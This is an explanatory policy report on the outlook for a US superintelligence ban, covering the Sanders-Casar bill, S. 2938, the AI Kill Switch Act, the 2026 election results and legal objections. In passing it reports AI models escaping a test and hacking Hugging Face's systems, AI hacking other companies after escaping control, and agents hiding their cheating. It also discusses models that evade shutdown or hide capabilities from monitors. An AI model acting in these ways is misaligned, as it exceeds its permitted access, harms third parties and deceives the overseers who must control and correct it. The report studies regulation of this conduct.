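# Prospects for a superintelligence ban in the US Congress

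## What a federal ban would require and where Congress stands

A federal ban on superintelligence would be an act of Congress that forbids anyone to develop or deploy artificial intelligence that exceeds human abilities at most or all cognitive tasks. The United States has no such law. The idea became a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Two months later Democrats won both the House of Representatives and the Senate. They take over in January 2027 and plan a good deal of AI legislation. President Donald Trump, a Republican who opposes mandatory rules for AI, stays in office until January 2029. Supporters of a ban will therefore have to start again in a friendlier Congress, and any bill it passes will still go to Trump.

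### What the words mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the term applies to different models as newer ones come out. The Associated Press recalled in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) that two years earlier the public knew AI mainly as a tool for help with research and images. Frontier models now solve complex, multistep problems on their own and write their own internal code.

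Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most cognitive work about as well as a person can. Superintelligence exceeds that level. Neither term has a settled technical test, which makes legislating harder because current systems already outperform people at some tasks and fall short at others. A statute has to specify how many tasks count, who measures performance, and which humans set the standard. An average adult is a much lower standard than the best experts in every field. Each bill in Congress sets these criteria differently.

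Superintelligence, by most accounts, does not exist yet, so a ban would mostly prohibit attempts to build it, whereas Congress can regulate frontier models as existing products.

A ban in the strict sense stays in force until Congress repeals it, which takes as many votes as enactment did. A pause lifts when a stated condition is met, for example when a regulator certifies that developers can control the systems they want to build. Whoever drafts a pause has to write that condition and name the official who judges it. A licensing rule allows development to continue, but only by companies that an agency has approved. In practice, a license with a standard that no company can meet works as a ban, and so does a pause with an impossible condition. Even so, a member of Congress who would never vote to outlaw a technology may be quite willing to make its developers apply for permission.

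### What put the subject before Congress in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. OpenAI admitted that the models had gone out of control in an "unprecedented" way, according to a news report that Ted Lieu's office posted as *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The incident gave Congress an example of loss of control that a leading developer acknowledged and that involved another company's computers, whereas earlier warnings had relied largely on forecasts and laboratory demonstrations.

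Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first legislative response, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model. Developers would have to report incidents to the government and keep the technical means to shut their models down. The bill would not stop anyone from building a more capable system. Moran said when he introduced it that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should."

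In September, current and former employees of AI companies publicly warned about the technology, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act dates from the same month. Some on the left were skeptical of the alarm that followed. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why Democrats should panic when they could use existing laws. They also suggested that a slowdown could be driven more by Anthropic's and OpenAI's heavy spending than by concern for safety. Their suspicion about motives doesn't explain the July break-in, which OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid, but it does show that distrust of AI companies can lead a Democrat away from a ban as easily as toward one.

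By October, the incident had led Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior Democrats on House committees to ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had acted in ways the designers did not intend (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026).

### From bill to law

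The executive branch already has some power over AI releases. Lieu pointed out in July that the Department of Commerce had "awkwardly" invoked an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public for a time. That kind of order catches a finished model on its way to users, and the administration that issues it can withdraw it. A lasting prohibition on building a class of system, with penalties attached, needs a statute, and a statute has to pass through these steps:

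1. **Introduction.** Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. This takes no vote.
2. **Committee.** The chamber refers the bill to one or more committees. A committee that wants to advance it holds a markup, a meeting to amend the text, and sends it to the full chamber by majority vote.
3. **House floor.** Passage takes a simple majority of those voting, which is 218 if all 435 members vote.
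4. **Senate floor.** Passage again takes a simple majority, but most bills first need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.
5. **Agreement on one text.** Both chambers must pass identical wording. If their versions differ, each votes again, by majority, on a common one.
6. **The President.** The bill becomes law if the President signs it, or if he leaves it unsigned for ten days (not counting Sundays) while Congress is in session.
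7. **Override.** If the President vetoes the bill, two-thirds of those voting in each chamber can enact it anyway. With full attendance that means 290 representatives and 67 senators.

Either the House or the Senate can take up a bill first. Congress could also add a ban to a larger bill that it has to pass every year, in which case the ban might not need its own floor vote. The larger bill would still go to the President.

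Most bills stop at step 2, usually without a vote. A committee's chair decides which bills get a markup and can ignore the rest. A change of majority therefore matters a lot, even for a proposal that many in the new majority do not support, because it changes who decides which bills get a hearing.

### The calendar

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, however far it has advanced. This applies to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, and the AI evaluation bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. To try again, sponsors must reintroduce their bills and gather cosponsors again. The bills also get new numbers and committee referrals. Sponsors can reuse the text and the record of any hearings.

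Congress is unlikely to pass a ban in the few weeks before the changeover. Republicans hold both chambers until then, and according to Claims Journal, the Congress they have led has largely promoted AI development and declined to restrict it.

The 120th Congress runs from 3 January 2027 to 3 January 2029, and Trump's term ends seventeen days later, on 20 January. Supporters of a ban therefore cannot pass a bill late in the session and hold it for his successor. They would need his signature, his inaction or a veto override. Otherwise they would have to wait for the 121st Congress and start again at step 1.

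### The new majorities

As of 2 December, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026). Republicans had won at least 173, according to an earlier ABC News report, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Three seats are undecided, so the final Democratic total will be between 259 and 262. In Minnesota's 1st District, the Republican incumbent, Brad Finstad, asked for a recount after trailing by 324 votes, and the state expects to certify the result on 8 December. The other two seats, both in Louisiana, have runoffs on 12 December.

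Democrats gained nine Senate seats and will have a caucus of 56, according to *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026). Alaska was the last Senate race that the Associated Press called. The 56 include two non-Democrats who caucus with the party, according to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026).

| Chamber | Democratic caucus | Republicans | Undecided | Democratic leader in January 2027 |
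|---|---|---|---|---|
| House (435) | 259 | 173 | 3 | Hakeem Jeffries, nominee for speaker |
| Senate (100) | 56 | 44 | 0 | Chuck Schumer, majority leader |

House Democrats have a comfortable margin for ordinary legislation, since 41 of them could vote against a bill and 218 would remain. The Senate caucus has 56 members, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. The nine seats that Democrats flipped include Texas, Kansas, South Carolina and Mississippi. Many of the incoming senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states, as MPR News observed in *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The party alone can supply at most 56 Senate votes for a ban, and probably well under that.

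Both leadership questions are close to settled. House Democrats nominated Jeffries, of New York, for speaker by 251 votes to 11, and he will need 218 votes in the full House (Rosenberg, 2026, *Jeffries Poised to Make History as Democrats Nominate Him for Speaker*). The full House votes on 3 January (Solender, 2026, *House Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker*). In a joint statement, a group of newly elected progressives opposed him over health care, immigration enforcement, money in politics and Gaza, but did not list AI among their reasons.

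Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for the Senate Democratic leadership and made the pace of AI legislation one of his arguments, saying that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks. Schumer won the secret ballot on 1 December by 38 to 12 (Lee, 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*). The result is not evidence of a 12-member bloc for tougher AI law, because the two senators whose reasons Lee quoted, Peter Welch of Vermont and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, spoke about change and giving the caucus a choice and did not mention AI.

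### What Democratic leaders plan to do about AI

Democrats had not agreed on an approach before the election. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that preferred cooperation and compromise and another that wanted sweeping regulation. By then, House Democrats had set up a panel, which included Lieu, to work out which AI policies to pursue if they won. Senate Democrats spent November debating how to establish guardrails quickly, and one senator proposed a select committee on AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

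Three subjects recur in the plans that Claims Journal collected just after the election: protecting consumers from higher electricity costs caused by data centers, independent testing of advanced AI systems, and liability for harm from AI products. Schumer named electricity costs as a priority. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, a leading House Democrat on AI, intends to push bills on testing and liability. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI developers, the closest of these ideas to a licensing rule.

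Public statements about the plans describe regulation rather than prohibition. Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of responsible regulation "while also fostering innovation." *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Schumer's office promised comprehensive legislation on the risks to national security, workers and consumers that would keep America "at the forefront of innovation." Someone writing an agenda with a ban in mind would be unlikely to choose this language, though the references to innovation don't rule one out, since a leader could support a ban on superintelligence while promoting innovation in less advanced AI.

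AI legislation also has to compete for time. The 100-day agenda that ABC News described opens with quick votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits, alongside a large program of investigations into the administration. Hearings on AI are easier to arrange than laws are to pass, because committee chairs can compel testimony without the President's consent. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has already said that AI executives should testify under oath.

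Van Hollen's plan came closer to a ban than anything from the party's leaders. In a letter to Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, which Giella reported on 23 November, he called for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a bipartisan joint committee. He also wanted legislation to prohibit recursive self-improvement where it could allow AI agents to evade human controls such as kill switches. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. A company could comply with the prohibition and still try to build superintelligence by other means. Van Hollen was the losing candidate, and Schumer has not said whether he will take up the plan.

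## Writing the prohibition

Van Hollen wanted to prohibit one way of building superintelligence, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit it however a company built it. The bill, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, would also ban less capable systems with certain dangerous abilities, pause advanced AI, and create a Cabinet department to enforce the rules. It lapses in January, but its text is the obvious model for the next one. Casar already treats it as a model. In an interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and when asked how that would work, he pointed to his September bill with Sanders, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

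### Two dates and two versions

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026. That day's press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming legislation." Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text, though they had published a short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) incorrectly reported that the bill was introduced on 3 September. It was introduced almost three weeks later.

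The text came out on Wednesday 23 September, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the same date for the bill's introduction. The bill still had no number that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but the Senate version is now S. 5493. Press accounts name only Sanders and Casar as sponsors.

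The Senate sent two earlier AI bills to its Commerce Committee: Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and Sanders's own *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A ban would therefore most likely go to Commerce, though other committees could also claim a bill that creates a Cabinet department and new crimes.

Critics who reacted on 3 September had only the summary, and the central definition seems to have changed before the 23rd.

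### What the bill would prohibit

The permanent ban would prohibit any person or company from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. A system counts as superintelligence if it outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model with modest general knowledge but an extraordinary ability to design pathogens might meet only the second test.

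The bill also bans systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes a company's internal use. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

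The words "possess" and "fund" extend this ban to anyone who holds a copy of a model and to investors. In the sponsors' summary, the ban on superintelligence itself covers only development and deployment.

The pause would apply to "advanced" AI systems, defined as those trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetical operations, such as multiplications. Stan reports this definition from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that threshold, so the pause would almost certainly cover every frontier model of 2026. It would start immediately and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

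Full staffing is an odd condition for ending a pause. The President nominates a department's senior officials, the Senate confirms them, and Congress has to fund the rest of the staff. An administration that disliked the pause would have a strong incentive to fill the posts quickly and issue lenient rules. A Senate that blocked nominees, or a budget too small to hire enough staff, could keep the pause in force for years.

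### The department and the penalties

Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a Cabinet-level agency advised by a board of experts. Companies would submit a plan to the department before developing an advanced system and would need its final approval before releasing one to the public. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would also need a federal charter. After the pause, the bill would therefore impose the kind of licensing rule some Democrats already favor and permanently ban anything a license cannot cover.

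According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. A company with a prohibited model might therefore be able to keep a version of it if engineers could remove the dangerous capability.

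Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years "in some cases," according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The sponsors' summary compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face dissolution, which the summary calls the "corporate death penalty." A federal agency ordinarily can't dissolve most American companies, because states incorporate them, but it could revoke a federal charter that it had issued.

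Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and disregard it. That standard suits drunk driving, where everyone knows the risk, but it is harder to apply to AI training because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. An engineer who suspected that the next model might be able to automate research, and trained it anyway, could be guilty without wanting that result. The sponsors would presumably reply that they want to stop engineers from taking that very risk.

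### How two bills define superintelligence

The summary of 3 September defined superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." Accounts of the text published on or after 23 September leave out "match." Cappelletti wrote of a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability," Roll Call also used "exceeds," and Stan wrote that the system "beats" human performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors probably raised the threshold from equaling people in many areas to surpassing them in most. But the evidence is indirect, because reporters paraphrase, and Sanders's office used "surpass" on 3 September, the same day the summary used "match or exceed."

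The difference is large in practice. With "match" in the definition, the bill would have permanently banned AGI as well as superintelligence.

The other test seems to have changed too. In the summary, disempowering humanity included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government," a phrase the later accounts do not mention. Undermining a government is much easier than destroying humanity, and a good propaganda system might be able to do it. In public remarks that Grabien posted as *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar instead described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off, which neither test in the bill measures directly.

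S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of these characteristics:

1. It can work "autonomously and effectively" for long periods, in settings without fixed limits and toward broad goals.
2. It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
3. It can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve its own functions independently, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight."

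Sanders and Casar seem to have started from this text. Their September summary repeats several of its phrases word for word, including the one about easy modification. Without that phrase, a company could stay legal by holding back one easy final step of training.

Each definition covers some systems that the other does not. Because S. 2938 requires all three characteristics, it excludes a program that answers questions better than any human expert but takes no action on its own and cannot alter itself. That program would be superintelligence under the Sanders-Casar bill. An autonomous system that only equals people across most tasks, and might be able to rewrite itself, meets the S. 2938 definition but not the Sanders-Casar one, which requires a system to exceed human performance.

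The stakes also differ because S. 2938 would set up a federal testing program, where the definition mostly guides what testers look for. Nobody would go to prison for meeting it, so Hawley and Blumenthal could use words like "potentially" and "plausibly." The same bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" so broadly that any system behaving contrary to its instructions would qualify, which could describe an ordinary software bug. That breadth is harmless in a bill that collects data but would be a serious problem in a criminal statute.

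### Applying the definitions to a current model

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, Reason reports. According to Sanders's office, Anthropic is one of three companies that have acknowledged that their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems.

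| Clause | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanders-Casar bill** | | |
| Exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Strong results on many tasks, uneven on others | Depends on which humans set the standard |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | No public demonstration | Probably not |
| Precursor: automates or greatly accelerates AI research | METR's estimate | Probably |
| Precursor: hacks into computers | Anthropic's acknowledgment | Yes |
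| Precursor: deceives humans | OpenAI's agents hid their cheating in July, and a comparable model probably could too | Probably |
| Precursor: helps design weapons | The sponsors cite the use of AI to create new viruses | Disputed |
| Precursor: modifies its own functions | Frontier models write internal code, usually under human direction | Disputed |
| **S. 2938** | | |
| Works autonomously for long stretches | Frontier models solve multistep problems on their own | Probably |
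| Matches or exceeds people in most domains or tasks | As in the first row, but equaling people is enough | Arguably |
| Could potentially modify itself and escape control | Research automation and the recent escapes | Arguably |

The permanent ban would probably not cover these models, at least if "exceeds" means exceeding skilled people, but the ban on precursors would cover any model with even one of the listed traits. The sponsors more or less concede that current models qualify. They wrote in their September press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI," and Reason concludes that by their own description the bill would outlaw systems already in use. A company's lawyers would have no obvious answer on hacking. On research, they could argue that the models have sped up parts of the process without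 automating it, because people still choose the questions and check the results.

If that reading is right, Anthropic would have to stop both selling the models and using them internally. Its investors would be funding a prohibited system. Anyone who had downloaded a freely available model with one of the traits, including universities and hobbyists, would possess it illegally. Anthropic could try to remove the ability under the department's supervision, but a model uses largely the same knowledge to break into a computer as to find and repair security flaws, so removing it might ruin the model as a programming tool.

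The same models arguably meet all three clauses of the definition in S. 2938, so that definition may be easier to meet than the general-ability test in the Sanders-Casar bill, even though it looks narrower. Meeting it would have much smaller consequences. S. 2938 requires developers of any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in the testing program, so Anthropic would have to participate regardless of its models' abilities. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

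Casar correctly told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, because most AI software is far too small and limited to be affected. For frontier models, though, most of the restrictions would come from the precursor clause rather than the ban on superintelligence named in the title. A member of Congress who voted for the bill because of its title could easily be surprised by that.

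### What should trigger a ban, and which act it should forbid

The Sanders-Casar bill uses general capability, computing power and specific dangerous abilities as triggers, each for a different provision. A simpler bill could rely on any one of them.

General capability is closest to what the public fears, and it stays relevant however engineers build the next system. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a company may discover that it has broken the law only after doing so. To forbid development on this basis, someone has to predict what a training run will produce, which is presumably why the bill calls for plans in advance.

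A threshold based on computing power avoids that problem, because a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the chips and electricity used. But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. As methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually allows more capable systems. S. 2938 sets its threshold ten times higher than the Sanders-Casar bill does and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. This keeps the decision with elected members, but the definition can change only as quickly as Congress acts.

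A ban could be defined by specific abilities, which have an obvious link to harm and which testers can check for one at a time. But this definition could also cover useful products, since chemistry that helps with a weapon may help with a drug. A model might also hide an ability during a test, so a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the ability is absent. The definition of "scheming behavior" in S. 2938 includes this possibility.

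Sanders's earlier data center moratorium bill, of 25 March, used a cruder trigger. It would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation to protect the public from AI. Construction is hard to hide, and banning it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. But the bill would also block data centers meant for other kinds of computing, and it would not restrict what AI developers train in existing ones.

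A ban must also specify which act it forbids. S. 2938 regulates deployment, which it defines as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. This is relatively easy to police because releases are public, and it leaves laboratory research free. But a ban on release alone would not have applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models escaped during a safety exercise, when the company had not deployed them in this sense. The Sanders-Casar bill closes this gap by covering development and internal use. To enforce it, the government would need people inside companies who can see what is happening there, and would have to decide when research becomes development.

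A capability trigger works best for a ban on deployment, because by then there is a model to test. For a ban on development, computing power works better as the first filter, with tests for dangerous abilities during training. The Sanders-Casar bill includes all of these elements, but its precursor ban covers the widest range of acts and uses the trigger that is hardest to verify in advance.

### The cost of a ban and the judgment of experts

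The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, called the bill "a profound mistake" on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, granted that advanced AI raises real questions but argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He thought a ban made no sense when policymakers were worrying about affordability.

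Castro described the bill as a ban on "advances in artificial intelligence." That fairly describes the pause and the precursor clause, but it is less fair to the ban on systems that could disempower humanity, since cheaper medicine doesn't require such systems. Casar also said he was excited about medical breakthroughs when he presented the text. The two sides disagree about whether a law can stop the dangerous systems without also stopping useful ones that are slightly less capable. Castro's objection is strong to the extent that a law can't do this.

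Supporters can reply that Congress regularly leaves such boundaries to experts. The law on medicines requires a drug to be safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a particular drug is. Under the Controlled Substances Act, the Attorney General can even make it a crime to possess a drug without authorization, by adding the drug to the controlled list after health officials have evaluated it. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a version of this power for temporary listings. Congress could likewise forbid superintelligence in general terms and let the department specify, test by test, which systems count.

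Drug regulators can analyze a substance and draw on decades of clinical trials, but AI evaluators have few agreed tests, and a new model may make last year's test useless. Congress would also have to grant the power explicitly. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous. A department that relied on an unclear phrase such as "could lead to" would have to persuade a judge that its reading was the best one.

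### Could a criminal ban survive in court?

Vagueness is the most serious legal objection. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and not to invite arbitrary enforcement. A characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence might be almost anything, including a better memory or faster chips. The objection is stronger if the six listed traits are only examples and not the whole definition, because the clause would then resemble one that the Supreme Court struck down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). That clause raised sentences for people with earlier convictions for certain listed crimes, or for any other crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury."

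In *Johnson*, the Court objected partly to making judges imagine a typical version of a crime and estimate its risk. It distinguished this from laws that apply a standard of risk to what somebody actually did. A ban on systems that score above a published mark on a named test would therefore be much safer from a vagueness challenge than one that required a jury to guess where a trait might lead. *Reason* also complains that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. That is untidy, but a prosecutor could rely instead on the listed trait about automating research.

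Approval in advance would also help the ban survive a vagueness challenge, because in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) the Court treated vagueness as less of a problem for businesses that can ask an agency what a rule means. A company could submit its plan to the department and get an answer, but only once the department existed. If the precursor ban took effect on enactment, companies would face the greatest risk of prosecution in the months when they had the least guidance, so a careful drafter would delay that clause until the department opened. A delay would also give people who already hold prohibited models time to surrender them.

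The free-speech objection rests on cases in which courts treated computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the government can still regulate protected code. The next year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A ban on training a model would also target function rather than expression. The trained model is a file of billions of numbers that no one reads as an argument, so its claim to protection is probably weaker than source code's. The objection would be stronger if prosecutors used the words "develop" or "fund" against people who publish research papers or pay for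 them. An exception for publishing research would remove most of that risk.

The last objection is that the Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Courts have usually not required payment when the state destroys property to prevent harm to others. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees, and the Supreme Court held that the state owed them nothing for the value of the standing trees. AI companies would argue that the cedars were already spreading a disease, while the danger from a model is only a forecast. They would have a better case if the department kept a confiscated model and ran it on government computers for its own use, because in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*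 (2015) the Court required compensation when the government took part of farmers' raisin crops.

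## Narrower bills that could lead to a ban

Most of the legal problems with the Sanders-Casar bill come from making it a crime to build or possess a model. Several other bills in the 119th Congress would leave development legal and give the government a smaller power, such as the right to test a model or shut one down after an accident. They matter because Congress could pass one even if it refuses to outlaw superintelligence, and enforcing a later ban would require testers, inspectors and access to the companies' computers.

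### Compulsory testing under S. 2938

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, which Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment. The department's national laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest computers, so they already have the cleared staff and secure buildings needed for classified testing.

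Every developer whose system took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train would have to take part. If the Secretary of Energy asked, the developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Companies guard the weights closely because anyone who has them and enough computers can run a copy of the model. Government testers would try to get past the model's safeguards, estimate how likely it is to escape control or be used as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and give the developer a formal report.

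A developer that does not participate in the testing may not deploy its system. But the bill sets no standard for systems to meet, so a company could release a model immediately after it did very badly in the tests. The bill also doesn't define "participate", so a Secretary could delay a release for months by requesting more material, or could trust the industry and ask for almost nothing.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in a framework that OpenAI proposed, under which federal evaluators would test models before release but could not block them. Unlike S. 2938, OpenAI's framework would let a developer go ahead with a release if the evaluators missed a deadline.

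### What a fine of $1 million a day would deter

The bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day is small for a leading developer. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day, so the minimum fine is about 0.5% of what the company takes in.

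If Anthropic cared only about money, it would break the law if keeping its weights out of government hands were worth more to it than the fine, about half a percent of its revenue. Revenue overstates what the company could spare, because it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, roughly $6 million a day. The fine would have increased that loss by about a sixth, but investors who accept losing $6 million a day would probably accept losing $7 million.

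So the minimum fine would not deter a company of this size. The bill sets no maximum, and a court could presumably go much higher, although the text does not say who imposes the fine or how to choose the amount. A company that sells to federal agencies or wants to list its shares also has good reasons not to break federal law openly. For most start-ups, even the minimum of $365 million a year would be ruinous.

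A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid this imbalance. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

### From test results to a ban

The Department of Energy's testing program could lead to a ban only if Congress passed a new act. Before that, the testers would have to find that some system was approaching superintelligence or could escape human control, and the Secretary would have to propose a response. The bill requires a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, including recommendations on licensing and proposals for monitoring AI hardware. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the program must also develop options for "preventing or managing" it, up to nationalization.

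Nationalization could easily make a ban less likely. A government that took over the leading laboratories might shut down their riskiest projects, or it might continue them in secret for military use.

The timetable is also slow. If S. 2938 were reintroduced in the new Congress and became law on 1 July 2027, the program would have to exist by 29 September, and the plan would be due on 25 June 2028, a little over four months before a presidential election. The Congress that received the plan would have about six months remaining, so a ban based on it would almost certainly be left to the next Congress and President. Trump's Energy Secretary would write the first version of the plan and could lawfully recommend very mild oversight. But later Secretaries would have to update the plan every year until the program expired in July 2034, seven years after enactment.

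The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an assessment from MIRI's governance team written in a personal capacity, called the bill "a great first step." It praised the duty to disclose before deployment, the attention to catastrophic risks, the deadline for a permanent plan and the precedent of imposing even small burdens on AI developers.

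MIRI found two gaps. The plan does not have to deal with superintelligence built abroad, and developers do not have to disclose anything before they start training a system or use it internally.

The bill may reach slightly further than that criticism implies. It defines a developer to include someone "taking steps to initiate a training run," and the duty to hand over material on request does not depend on deployment, so a determined Secretary could argue for access while training was under way. But the bill covers a system that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that a developer has no such duty until a run passes that figure.

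### Shutting down a model after an incident

The other bills differ mainly in what they would let the government stop.

| Bill | What the government could stop | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Release of a system whose developer refuses testing | Until the developer takes part | Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Operation of a model after a serious incident | No limit in the text | House Homeland Security Committee |
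| Frontier Act (H.R. 9925) | Development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | House Energy and Commerce Committee, and House Science Committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No model, though agencies and contractors could keep AI agents off their own networks | Not applicable | Introduced in September 2026 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Construction and upgrading of AI data centers | Until a new law ends it | Introduced in both chambers |

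On 3 August, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the Kill Switch, Frontier and moratorium bills as introduced, with no further progress. Policy Soup's *H.R. 9917 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) list the committee assignments of the two House safety bills.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after a "covered incident." Such incidents include interference with a shutdown command, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could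 cost up to $20 million a day, about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue.

The bill sets no time limit on a shutdown order, so one model could stay off indefinitely. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill calls for the supervised destruction of superintelligence. The company could also keep training a successor, because an order applies to a technology already involved in an incident.

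News reports tied the bill to the July break-in at Hugging Face, but its text is timestamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. That may be why the bill fits the incident poorly. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's models were being tested when they escaped. Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion ended when the models reached another company's servers.

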